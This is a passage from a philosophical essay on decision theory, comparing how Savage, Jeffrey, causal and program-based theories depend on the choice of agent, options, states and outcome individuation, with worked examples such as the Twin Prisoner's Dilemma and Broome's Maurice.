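If the chance of a match is 90% whichever move you make, this table gives the same values we got from EDT earlier, 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Matching is probabilistically independent of your act, so the table meets EDT's requirement. It fails CDT's requirement because the other player's move is already fixed, so switching your own would turn a match into a mismatch. The table with the other player's moves as states meets CDT's requirement but fails EDT's. Applying Savage's formula to the two tables gives opposite recommendations, and the formula doesn't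 determine which table to use.

### Small worlds

Savage knew that his theory relied on a simplified picture of the world, and held that it was strictly valid only in a small world, where, as he put it, you can always look before you leap. In a large world, you must cross some bridges when you come to them, because you cannot work through every possibility beforehand. Ken Binmore recounts this distinction in *Making decisions in large worlds* and argues that a general account of decisions under uncertainty must therefore go beyond Savage's theory.

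A consequence in a small world is usually an uncertain prospect in a larger one. Passing the exam may or may not lead to a job, and the job may or may not be pleasant. This can lead Savage's method to attribute the wrong beliefs to an agent. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and can bet on either to win an umbrella. The umbrella is worth 3 to them in the rain and 1 in dry weather, so a bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a bet on dry weather 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An observer who treats "gets an umbrella" as one consequence with a fixed utility will conclude that the agent considers rain three times as likely as dry weather, a probability of 75%. This is wrong because the observer has divided the consequences too coarsely, counting an umbrella in the rain and an umbrella in dry weather as the same consequence.

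The philosopher James Joyce defends the use of small worlds in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). An agent can refine a decision problem by splitting its states and consequences further, in principle until the description covers everything the agent cares about. Joyce calls the result the grand-world problem. Nobody can write it down, but an agent can reasonably act on a small-world version if they have good reason to think that refining it would not change their choice.

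This is a persuasive account of how people can responsibly simplify. A traveller choosing between a bus and a taxi need not consider the bus's engine, because they can tell that the engine won't affect the choice. On this account, a coarse division is also more than a convention, because one can criticise it by pointing to a detail that would reverse the decision.

Refinement does much less to justify the choice of agent. If we added every physical fact about the two rooms to the twins' table, it would still be a table for a single player with two moves. The four-pair list, refined in the same way, would still be a table for a pair of players. These two fully detailed tables would lead to different recommendations. Joyce's test compares coarser and finer versions of one agent's problem, so it gives no reason to prefer either starting point.

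### Jeffrey and Bolker's single algebra

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids most of Savage's divisions by replacing states, consequences and acts with one kind of object, the proposition. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied much of the mathematics. The propositions form an algebra, which means that an agent who can consider A and B can also consider "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Every proposition that the agent considers possible has both a probability and a desirability. The algebra can include "I will defect" as well as "It will rain", so the agent can have beliefs about their own acts.

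Jeffrey's agent also doesn't have to rank acts they consider absurd, because the theory requires them to rank only logical combinations of propositions. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.001 to nuclear war next week, 0.5 to fine weather and one in a billion to receiving a billion dollars, and thinks no two of these can happen together. The agent's utilities for them are –1,000, 1 and 100. On Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of "war or fine weather" is about –1, because fine weather is much more likely than war. The desirability of "war or a billion dollars" is almost –1,000, because war is much more likely than the money. The agent therefore prefers "war or fine weather", even though they prefer the money to fine weather.

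Savage's agent would have to compare two acts that both lead to war if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, one leads to fine weather and the other to the money. The agent would have to prefer the act with the money. Herrmann discusses this contrast and concludes that Jeffrey's theory stays closer to the agent's own picture of the world. But unless further conditions hold, more than one probability function will fit preferences over Jeffrey's propositions, so these preferences determine less than preferences over Savage's acts do.

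The desirability of a proposition follows the formula that EDT uses, and the states in that formula can form any partition whatever. They need not be independent of the acts in any sense, because the formula already uses the probability of each state given the act. The student may keep the original columns, pass and fail, and get 8.1 and 2.8. Splitting a column makes no difference either. Suppose the student divides passes into high and narrow ones:

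| | High pass | Narrow pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.3 × 11 | 0.6 × 8 | 0.1 × 0 | 8.1 |
| Don't study | 0.05 × 13 | 0.15 × 9 | 0.8 × 1 | 2.8 |

The totals stay the same because the utility of a coarse outcome is the average of the utilities of the finer ones, weighted by probability. For a student who studies, passing had a utility of 9, and (0.3 × 11 + 0.6 × 8) ÷ 0.9 is also 9. This property, called partition invariance, removes much of the difficulty about small worlds, at least for an agent whose utilities average in this way. Jeffrey's theory needs no lowest level of description at which the true consequences appear, and his algebra has no such level, since every possible proposition in it divides into further ones.

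Of the theories considered here, Jeffrey's therefore assumes the least about states. It still depends on which propositions the algebra contains, and it still needs a list of options. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this content is all that distinguishes acts from other propositions. Nothing in the formal theory marks some propositions as being in the agent's power, and Herrmann concludes that the options come from outside it. (He goes on to propose a way of deriving them from the agent's own probabilities and desires.)

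Because of partition invariance, EDT doesn't need an approved list of states, but it still needs an approved list of options. At 90% similarity, "I defect" has a desirability of 1.4. It divides into "I defect and my twin cooperates", with a desirability of 5, and "I defect and my twin defects", with a desirability of 1. If the twin's move is a state, the agent weights these values by probability and adds them, and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 gives 1.4 again. If the two propositions are options, the agent chooses the one worth 5, which is higher than anything else in the game. The two cases have the same propositions, probabilities and desirabilities, and differ only in which propositions count as the agent's to choose.

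### What causal decision theory adds

CDT needs the same list of options and also needs a particular partition. Brian Skyrms's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, makes the requirement explicit. It sorts the relevant facts into those that the agent's act may influence, C, and those that it may not, K:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K & A) × U(C & K & A)]

The inner sum runs over C and the outer sum over K. Suppose the exam is equally likely to be easy or hard, and studying doesn't affect which. A student who studies is certain to pass an easy exam and has a 0.8 chance of passing a hard one. Without studying, the chances are 0.4 for an easy exam and 0 for a hard one. Studying is then worth 9 if the exam is easy and 7.2 if it is hard, an average of 8.1. Not studying is worth 4.6 and 1, an average of 2.8. If the student instead used pass and fail as K, not studying would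 again have the higher value.

This sorting requires knowing who the agent is as well as what causes what, because K holds the facts that *this agent* cannot influence. A single student cannot change how hard the exam is, but the whole class might, by petitioning the lecturer. If the class is the agent, the exam's difficulty moves from K to C. Likewise, the other twin's move belongs in K if the agent is the person in this room, but it is part of the act if the agent is the pair.

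Robert Stalnaker's version of CDT, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed, does not use a special partition K. It weights outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I were to defect, the other player would cooperate", which still refer to the agent as "I".

Other causal theorists use a graph, in which points stand for variables and arrows show which variables directly affect which. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the most widely used method of this kind. It represents an action as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Suppose a circuit doubles an input X to give Y, and then adds 1 to give Z:

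- Y = 2X
- Z = Y + 1

To find out what happens if someone sets Y to 0, one deletes the first equation, because it describes the mechanism that normally controls Y. The second equation then gives Z = 1. The same equations can be rewritten as X = Y/2 and Y = Z – 1. But if these describe the mechanisms, then Z controls Y and Y controls X. To set Y to 0, one now deletes the second equation, so X becomes 0 and nothing follows about Z. An agent therefore can't work out what an action will do from the equations alone. It also needs to know which mechanism each equation describes and which variable it is setting from outside.

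Pearl concludes from this that if a model included the entire universe, nothing would remain outside it to intervene, and causation would disappear from the model along with interventions. Scientists avoid the problem by studying part of the universe and treating the rest as background. The choice of part affects the direction of causation. Pearl's example is a person watching their own hand move. If we study the hand and the light and leave the brain outside, the hand's movement changes the path of the light. If we study the brain instead, the incoming light causes the hand to move.

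This is close to an admission that a version of CDT that treats choices as interventions needs a boundary around the agent before it can be applied. (Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of comparing such boundaries, start from the same need.) The remark has less force against causal theorists who define causation by what would have happened otherwise, because they can allow causes in a complete description of the universe. But they would still have to say which event in that description is the agent's act.

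### Choosing the variables

Drawing a causal graph also requires choosing variables, and some choices are bad. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses the example of total cholesterol. If one type of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it, raising total cholesterol by ten points has no definite effect on risk, because the effect depends on which type is raised. Better data would not help, since the problem is the variable itself.

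The philosopher James Woodward takes such cases to show that some sets of variables are better than others for finding causes. He favours variables that people can manipulate one at a time, that have well-defined effects, and whose causal relations stay stable as circumstances change. He denies that this makes causation a matter of taste, because once we want causal explanations, the system determines which variables will provide them. For example, pressure is a useful variable for gases partly because creatures of our size can measure and change it, but the physics of gases explains why we can.

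Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, is less confident that there is one correct set of variables. Peter Spirtes had shown that two different sets, with a rule for translating between them, can describe the same causal system equally well. Eberhardt extends this result to a broad class of linear models, then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help in choosing between the sets.

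The twins' game allows a simple version of this kind of translation. It can be described in terms of "your move" and "the other player's move", or in terms of "your move" and "whether the moves match". The values in either description determine the values in the other. Switching between them does not change CDT's advice, provided the causal information is translated too. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. If you cooperate, the moves match with probability p, and if you defect, they match with probability 1 – p. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, as before. The two tables gave different results earlier only because the "match" table kept the chance of a match at 90% for both acts, which CDT does not allow.

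A harmless change of variables is therefore different from a change in what the agent sets. We can add a third variable to the graph for the result of the reasoning that both players use, with an arrow to each player's move. If the agent sets only its own move, CDT recommends defection. If the agent sets the result of the shared reasoning, both moves follow from it, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

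All three variables might well meet Woodward's criteria. An experimenter could change one player's choice without changing the other's, and could also change the players' reasoning if it had a common source. But meeting the criteria doesn't determine which of the variables belongs to the agent.

Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, justifies variables more practically, by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. These limits can excuse a scientist for leaving something out, but it would be odd if they also determined who is choosing, since someone could then become a different agent by buying a better instrument.

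Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* shows that adding a variable can reverse CDT's usual advice, even for someone who rejects the program-based theories. The standard graph of Newcomb's problem contains the act, the prediction and the money, with no arrow from the act to the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn adds a variable for the decision, the state of mind that leads to the act. If the predictor responds to that state, the decision causes both the act and the prediction. An agent who evaluates decisions rather than acts should then decide to take only the opaque box.

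Spohn compares this with a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. In that case, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He regards the reasoning in both cases as CDT, because every arrow in the fuller graph stands for ordinary causation. The weak point, as he acknowledges, is that the agent must already have decided by the time the predictor looks, perhaps without having thought about the boxes.

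Spohn's method does not transfer easily to the twins, because each room contains its own decision and neither decision causes the other player's move. One would have to treat the two decisions as one variable to get cooperation, which again assumes an answer about who is choosing. His argument still makes it harder to regard the agent in CDT as settled, since two people can accept the same causal facts and disagree about whether the agent sets an act or a state of mind.

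### The extra input in program-based theories

The program-based theories have the same requirements. Yudkowsky's timeless theory uses Pearl's graphs, and he admitted in the thread that it includes no method for finding the right graph. He made the same criticism of Joyce's book on CDT, in which the probabilities of what would happen under each act are simply given.

But these theories also require knowledge that CDT does not. An agent who supposes that the theory itself recommends an option, as on Schwarz's reading in *On Functional Decision Theory*, must know where else in the world that recommendation makes a difference.

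In Dai's updateless theory, this knowledge is in the world program, the larger program that calls the agent's code, S. In a forum discussion, one participant objected that writing S in two places already assumes that both places depend on the agent's decision, which is what the theory was supposed to work out. Another replied that the world program is part of the problem's description, and that Dai had only translated the description faithfully.

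That reply is adequate for a puzzle, because its author may stipulate that two robots run the same code. It does not help when nobody has written the description in advance. For the sorting machine and the forecasting machine, a programmer could write the shared routine R twice, or write a separate routine for each machine. The programmer's choice may affect the advice unless the agent can prove how the two routines are connected.

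Another commenter in Hanson's thread had a point in replying that ordinary CDT does not depend on dividing agents into programs and data. A person in a room can work out what moving their hand will cause without knowing what program they run. Every theory does rely on a prior division of the world, but not necessarily the same one.

All the theories require an agent, a list of the agent's options, propositions or variables for describing the world, and a way to tell when two acts or outcomes are the same. Savage's theory and CDT also require suitable states or causal facts, while Jeffrey's form of EDT does not. Only the program-based theories require a specification of which other things in the world share the agent's computation or depend logically on its output.

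How much this extra input matters depends partly on how often people disagree about it. One commenter observed that the world doesn't divide uniquely into physical objects either. The reply was that the human scale has plenty of regularity, enough for even a flatworm to find its way through life. This is a fair defence of CDT's usual agent. A human body moves as a unit, one brain controls its parts, and nearly everyone draws its boundary in nearly the same place. Programs have no comparably familiar boundary, and the participants in Hanson's thread could not agree on one.

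The familiarity of the usual boundary around the agent is a reason to expect little trouble from it in ordinary cases, where both kinds of theory usually give the same advice. It is a weaker reason in the twins' game, where the two-move list and the four-pair list lead to different choices and the question is whether that boundary is the relevant one. Someone who rejects the program-based theories merely because they assume a view of the agent would have to reject CDT and EDT too. This does not answer Hanson's narrower objection that the program-based theories require an additional division and that their supporters have not agreed on how to make it.

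## What counts as one of the agent's options

Every theory in the last section needs a list of options, and Jeffrey's definition of an act, as a proposition the agent can make true, doesn't supply one. A proposition can be highly desirable without being an option. As Hedden points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), it would be excellent news that someone found a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but nobody can bring that about now, so it isn't something anyone ought to do.

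### How the list changes the advice

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines a walker deciding whether to eat a berry from a shrub. The berries are blueberries, but the walker thinks they may be tutsan berries, which are poisonous. Suppose the walker gives tutsan a probability of 0.6, and that eating a blueberry has a utility of 10, eating a tutsan berry has –100, and eating nothing has 0. "I eat a berry from this shrub" then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (–100) = –56, while "I eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of 10. Both propositions describe the same hand movement, and the walker can make both true. But if "I eat a blueberry" counts as an option, the walker should eat, because that option's expected utility doesn't include the risk of poison.

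This description is a problem because it includes a fact the walker doesn't know. Similarly, if a lottery ticket is going to lose, buying it is buying a losing ticket, but the buyer shouldn't describe the choice that way when deciding whether to buy it.

A description can also include too little. Suppose someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them on purpose. If you have resolved to keep them open, you will probably close them only by accident, so "I close my eyes" has a high expected utility even though you can't get the reward by choosing to close them.

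Agents can also be wrong about their options. Suppose a hotel guest in a fire thinks she can either wait in her room or take the stairs. The stairs are blocked, but there is a fire escape behind the curtain that she hasn't noticed. She would rather use either one than wait. It seems equally wrong to call her irrational for not using an exit she doesn't know about and to tell her to take stairs she can't take. Yet she believes she can take the stairs, and she considers that better than waiting.

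Finally, what an agent should do can depend on how we divide the same possibilities into options. In a case that Hedden adapts from earlier work, a professor is invited to write an article but expects to procrastinate if he accepts. Let accepting and writing be worth 10, accepting and not writing –10, and declining 0, with a 10% chance that he writes if he accepts. If his options are to accept or decline, accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (–10) = –8, so he should decline. If "accept and write" is an option, he should choose that. The same thing happened in the twins' game when "I defect and my twin cooperates" became an option, with the twin's move in place of the professor's later conduct.

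### Bodily acts

On the everyday view, an agent's options are the things they are able to do, mostly by moving their body. Hedden tests this view with a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and getting across would be better than taking a detour or going home, but she seriously doubts that she would make it. If fording the creek is an option, the expected-utility formula evaluates it on the assumption that she gets across, so it gives no weight to the chance that she tries and fails, which is what worries her most.

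Schwarz takes the point further by noting that a person can raise their arms only if they aren't paralysed. "I raise my arms" therefore rules out paralysis, so someone who dreads paralysis would seem to have a reason to raise their arms whenever they think of it.

Hedden also imagines a double of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but could not ford her own creek. If options are actual abilities, fording may be right for Jane and wrong for her double, though neither can tell which of them she is. Counting what an agent *believes* she can do removes this difference, but then what she ought to do may be impossible. Counting only what she *knows* she can do brings the difference back if both women are confident and only one is right.

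Hedden draws three requirements from these failures. An agent must be able to take each of her options, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. The third requirement depends on wanting advice that an agent could in principle follow from her own perspective. Someone who wants to know what would in fact turn out best for Jane doesn't need it.

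The word "able" also needs explaining. A person who falls out of a helicopter will keep falling whatever they want or believe, but at a fork in a path their beliefs and desires determine which way they go. Schwarz therefore counts an act as possible for an agent if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brings the act about. This fits ordinary choices well, but it requires knowing whose beliefs and desires to vary. In the twins' game, only one move changes if we vary one player's beliefs and desires, but both change if we vary the reasoning that runs in both rooms.

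### Decisions and tryings

Hedden himself proposes that an agent's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make at that moment, that is, propositions of the form "S decides at t to do such and such". Jane should evaluate deciding to ford the creek, taking into account the chance that the water sweeps her away. The professor's only options are the decisions open to him now. Even if he can decide to accept and write, he expects not to carry out that decision, so its expected utility is low and he should decide to decline.

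The proposal also takes into account the effects of the decision itself. Suppose you want to stay home from church, but you believe God punishes people who decide to miss it and forgives those who oversleep. If you are a heavy sleeper, staying home may have a high expected utility, because you would probably do it by oversleeping. But when you deliberate, you are making a decision, and deciding to stay home does not have a high expected utility.

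Some philosophers think an agent's options are tryings rather than decisions. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference with Benny, who hasn't noticed that someone has strapped down his arm. Benny decides to raise the arm, his nerves fire and his muscles contract, but the arm stays where it is. The firing and contracting are his trying, which comes between the decision and the outward act. Tryings seem safe to count as options because it is hard to fail at them. In *Trying without fail* (2024), Ben Holguín and Harvey Lederman argue, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, that anyone who tries to try to do something does try to do it. Mullen nonetheless settles on decisions, typically those the agent is certain she can make.

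Schwarz doubts that treating options as decisions, rather than physical acts, guarantees that an agent knows what her options are. A person can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it. Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon who watches your brain and strikes you down if you are about to make a certain decision. Whether you can make that decision depends on the demon as well as your beliefs and desires. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to a person in this position. Schwarz is also inclined to set such cases aside, but he points out that their possibility refutes the claim that an agent's mental state alone determines which decisions she can make.

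Decisions are also too coarse to serve as the agent's options. Jeffrey described a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind, the target and the quality of his rifle. The marksman has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding the gun. A decision to shoot at the target doesn't distinguish between them, and he has no idea how to carry out a decision to set his joints at exact angles.

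The letters S and t in Hedden's formula set the boundary of the agent. His list of options follows from his view that rationality makes demands only on a person at a moment. In the twins' game, S could be one player, or the pair if two people can decide something together, and the formula lists different decisions for each.

### Options without a description

The examples of the berries and the marksman place opposing requirements on how an option is described. The description must be general enough to leave open whatever the agent is unsure about, but specific enough to distinguish the option from everything else the agent could do. Schwarz thinks that no ordinary description of an act or a decision can always meet both.

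To solve this problem, Jeffrey once suggested treating an option as a set of probabilities instead of a single proposition. A robot on a slippery floor might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz likes much of this proposal, but he asks where the probabilities come from. If the robot learns that the floor is more slippery than it thought, its option may become a 50–50 chance of moving left, and it needs some way of working that out.

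Schwarz's solution is to give each available command a tag and treat the tags as the robot's options. Let X be the signal that normally sends the robot left, and let X\* be a new item in the robot's probability function that stands for this signal without describing it. At first the robot may have little idea what follows from X\*. By choosing X\* and watching what happens, it can learn that it moves left 90% of the time, and less often on wet floors. When the robot chooses X\*, it becomes certain only of X\*, which entails nothing about wheels, floors or walls. Schwarz proposes to model people in the same way, with inner control states in place of motor signals.

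This account assumes less about the agent's boundary than the others. The robot doesn't need to be told where its body ends, because it can learn what its commands tend to move. A player in the twins' game could likewise learn that one tag goes with cooperation in both rooms and another with defection in both. EDT and CDT would still disagree about whether the move in the other room should count in a tag's favour. But the tags belong to a single controller, whose beliefs and desires select from a given set of control states. Schwarz's model assumes this controller rather than deriving it.

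### Deriving control from the agent's own beliefs

Herrmann tries to identify an agent's options from her own probabilities and desirabilities, instead of taking a list of options as given. If you learn that your garden badly needs water, rain becomes more desirable to you but no more likely. Watering the garden also becomes more desirable, and you now expect to do it. When the probabilities of a set of alternatives follow their desirabilities in this way, Herrmann takes this as a sign that the agent regards those alternatives as under her control.

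To state this exactly, he distinguishes a fact E from the event L(E), in which the agent learns E and nothing more. It may rain without your hearing about it beforehand. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be a partition, such as "I take the umbrella" and "I leave it". In the strong form of the condition, there must be a possible learning event L(Eₙ) for each Aₙ such that:

1. U(Aₙ | Eₙ) > U(Aₘ | Eₙ) for every other member Aₘ
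2. P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) = 1

In words, Eₙ makes Aₙ the most desirable member, and an agent who learns Eₙ is certain to make Aₙ true. Any learning event that makes a member the most desirable must also make that member certain. Eₙ may be empty evidence, written ⊤, for the case where the agent learns nothing.

The weak form is for partial control, as when an agent can only try to make something true. It keeps the first line and replaces the second with:

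- P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) > P(Aₙ | Eₙ)
- P(Aₘ | L(Eₙ)) ≤ P(Aₘ | Eₙ) for every other member Aₘ

Learning Eₙ must make Aₙ likelier than it would be if Eₙ were merely true, and must not make any alternative likelier. Again, no learning event may make a member the most desirable without also making it likelier in this sense.

Take the umbrella example again, with the first set of utilities (5 for taking it, and 10 or 0 for leaving it) but a 0.4 chance of rain. If it is going to rain, there is an even chance that your phone warns you. You take the umbrella if you get a warning and otherwise leave it:

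| | Probability | What you do | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | Leave it | 10 |
| Rain, no warning | 0.2 | Leave it | 0 |
| Rain, warning | 0.2 | Take it | 5 |

If you learn of the rain, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0, and you are certain to take it. If you learn nothing, taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ 0.8 = 7.5, and you are certain to leave it. The partition into taking and leaving the umbrella therefore meets the strong condition. The partition into "it rains" and "it stays dry" does not, because dry weather is more desirable when you learn nothing but is not certain then.

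The condition is less reliable than this example suggests. If the chance of rain is 0.6, and the phone sometimes tells you when it will stay dry instead of when it will rain, you leave the umbrella only after hearing that it will stay dry. You have as much control over the umbrella as before, but the partition fails the condition. The proposition "I leave it" now has a desirability of 10, because you leave the umbrella only when it will be dry. This makes it the more desirable member even when you have learned nothing, and in that case you are certain not to do it. Comparing the two acts given that you have learned nothing, instead of given ⊤, does not solve the problem, because leaving the umbrella then has probability zero and Jeffrey's theory assigns no desirability to it.

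### Whether a player controls the twin's move

In the standard Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who follows EDT and expects to learn nothing new already knows that she will cooperate, so on Herrmann's account she has no decision to make. To apply his condition, we have to let her learn something that could change her mind.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the organisers have cancelled the reward for joint cooperation, so that it pays 0 instead of 3. If they have, there is a 50% chance that they tell both players before the game. If told, both players defect and get 1 each. Otherwise, they both cooperate.

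The player's own move meets the strong condition. If she learns of the cancellation, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 0, and she is certain to defect. If she hears nothing, cooperating is worth about 2.67 and defecting 1, and she is certain to cooperate.

The twin's move also meets the condition. If the players are perfect copies and know it, the player is certain that "my twin defects" is true exactly when "I defect" is. Any test that uses only her probabilities and desirabilities therefore gives the same result for both propositions.

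The result also holds if the twin matches her move only 90% of the time. She is then no longer certain what the twin will do, but the twin's move still meets the weak condition. If the organisers have cancelled the reward, the probability that the twin defects is 0.5, and it rises to 0.9 if she learns of the cancellation. Given the cancellation, she also prefers the twin to defect, because she gets an average of 0.9 when it defects and 0.5 when it cooperates. If she hears nothing, the probability that the twin cooperates rises from 0.82 to 0.9, and cooperation is the twin's more desirable move.

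The condition rules out the list of four pairs of moves. "I defect and my twin cooperates" is worth 5, more than any other pair, but hearing nothing doesn't make it more likely. So the condition separates what the player can expect to get by deliberating from what she only wishes for, though it doesn't separate her move from her twin's.

Herrmann leaves open whether meeting his condition is enough for control, and he considers two additions. One, based on a 1929 remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, would require an agent's acts to be independent of the past according to her own probabilities. He finds this too restrictive. In the twins case, for example, if the twin chose yesterday, the player's move today is evidence about the past, so even her own move would not count as controlled.

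The other addition replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones. The twin's move fails this causal version because it is caused by the organisers' message to the other room, not by the player's hearing the news. But this result depends on reading L(E) as "the player in this room learns E". If the agent is the reasoning that both players share, L(E) means that the news becomes an input to this reasoning, which affects both moves. Herrmann's condition can be used to derive an agent's options from her beliefs, desires and expected learning, but only once it is specified whose beliefs, desires and learning these are.

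### Probabilities for one's own acts

The derivation also requires an agent to have probabilities for her own acts, such as a 0.8 chance of leaving the umbrella. Spohn argued in 1977 that nobody has such probabilities for acts they are deliberating about, and Isaac Levi reached the similar conclusion that "deliberation crowds out prediction". James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have defended these probabilities.

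One of Spohn's arguments concerns betting. The odds a person accepts on a horse show how likely they think it is to win. But suppose you can do A, worth 10 to you, or B, worth 12, and someone offers you a bet that you will do A. If winning the bet would gain you 3, you will take it and do A, for a total of 13. You will do this whether you have to risk 1 or 100, because you can make sure of winning. Read as odds, your bet would suggest that your probability for A is at least 25% if you risk 1 and at least 97% if you risk 100.

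Rabinowicz and Hájek reply that offering the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. You may have thought you were unlikely to do A until someone offered to pay you for it. This seems right, and it shows that betting is a bad way to measure such probabilities, not that they don't exist. Rabinowicz adds that the argument would also rule out probabilities for your future acts, and most people on Spohn's side accept those probabilities.

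Levi's main argument, which doesn't depend on bets, starts with an agent who has finished weighing her options and is certain that she will choose the best one. She must then give every worse option a probability of zero. If an act with probability zero is not open to her, only the best option is open, and the rule "choose the best" doesn't exclude any open option.

Joyce argues that an act can still be open to an agent who is certain she won't do it. She is certain only because of what she has decided, and if she changed her mind, that evidence would change too. Hájek agrees that a person who is certain to choose the red wine can still choose the white. Herrmann objects that this credits the agent with a power she is certain she will never use, and so goes beyond what she herself believes about the world. He agrees with Joyce about the time before the choice and with Levi about the moment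 of choice. While the agent may still learn something relevant, she can be uncertain what she will do, and his condition applies. Once she has nothing more to learn, she knows what she will do, and he accepts that no choice remains.

This is a serious drawback, because a player who is certain that she will cooperate with her twin gives defecting a probability of zero, and so defecting has no desirability in Jeffrey's theory. She therefore can't say that cooperating is better. The simplest form of the game, in which everybody has been comparing payoffs of 3 and 1, would not be a decision problem for her. Joyce's view keeps the comparison, but only by taking it as given that defecting is something she could do.

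In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn now defends his principle mainly on grounds of economy. He grants that people can predict their own choices, including the one they are about to make, but holds that the prediction follows from the decision and contributes nothing to it. Even EDT uses only the probabilities of outcomes given each act, not the probability of the act itself. He also limits his principle to the acts the agent is now deciding between. She may assign probabilities to her later acts, because she may be unsure what situation she will face.

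This limit makes Spohn's view partly compatible with Herrmann's. Before any warning from the phone, your choice about the umbrella is still in the future, so Spohn could allow you to assign it a probability. Such probabilities would also have a use that Spohn overlooks in his argument from economy. They would help to identify your options before you use a decision rule to compare them, though they would not provide a list of options at the moment of choice.

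At the moment of decision, Spohn treats acts as having no causes within the agent's model, although an observer may know what causes them. Deleting the arrows that point to the acts at issue, as in Pearl's interventions, turns the observer's model into the agent's. In the twins' game, the observer's model doesn't determine whether one player's move is at issue or both players' moves are, so it doesn't determine which arrows to delete.

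## When two acts or outcomes count as the same

An agent with a list of options still has to assign a utility to the outcome of each. An outcome must have the same utility wherever it appears in the problem, so someone has to decide when two outcomes count as the same.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives an example in which she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Both drinks are in the house on both days, and each time she would have accepted some inconvenience to get the one she chose. If her flatmate lists the outcomes as "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", she seems to prefer coffee to tea and tea to coffee. But she had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. If the flatmate counts coffee before a meeting and coffee on an ordinary day as different outcomes, the conflict disappears.

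The axioms of decision theory depend on which acts or outcomes count as the same. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, to prefer A to C. It applies only if B is the same outcome in both comparisons. Without a rule for deciding when outcomes are the same, nobody can tell whether an agent has violated transitivity.

### Maurice's holidays

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice who might spend his holiday at home, in Rome or in the mountains. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome because visiting cities bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing. No utilities fit these preferences, since home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher one than mountaineering,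 and mountaineering a higher one than home.

Maurice can reply that "staying home" is really two outcomes, which differ in what he has refused:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having refused Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having refused mountaineering | 1 |

The three preferences no longer form a cycle. We don't need to split Rome into separate outcomes, because Maurice regards choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly.

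In Jeffrey's theory, dividing an outcome never changes the totals. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, considers whether this makes the split unnecessary and concludes that it doesn't. The desirability of plain "home" is an average of the desirabilities of the two finer outcomes. If Maurice thinks he is equally likely to have refused either trip, "home" is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. That is less than Rome and more than mountaineering, so choosing by the average would reverse both of his choices about home. When he actually chooses, he knows which trip he is refusing. Jeffrey's theory can represent that knowledge, but we can't use it to decide whether Maurice is entitled to care which trip he refuses.

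The same move works for people with weaker reasons for their preferences. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He explains that he hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If buying Fiat counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences can be ranked without a cycle, just as Maurice's can.

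Now suppose that every outcome includes the alternative refused. Maurice's choices then involve six outcomes:

- home, refusing Rome, over Rome, refusing home
- Rome, refusing mountaineering, over mountaineering, refusing Rome
- mountaineering, refusing home, over home, refusing mountaineering

No outcome appears in more than one comparison, so his choices cannot violate transitivity. The same would be true if he reversed any of them. If people may split outcomes without limit, no pattern of choices between pairs is irrational.

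This threatens a popular view of what decision theory does. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) describes a Humean as someone who thinks no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean adds that some sets of preferences are irrational together, and relies on axioms such as transitivity to identify them. If the axioms exclude nothing, the moderate has to agree with the extreme Humean that people can rationally choose in any pattern.

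### Broome's rule

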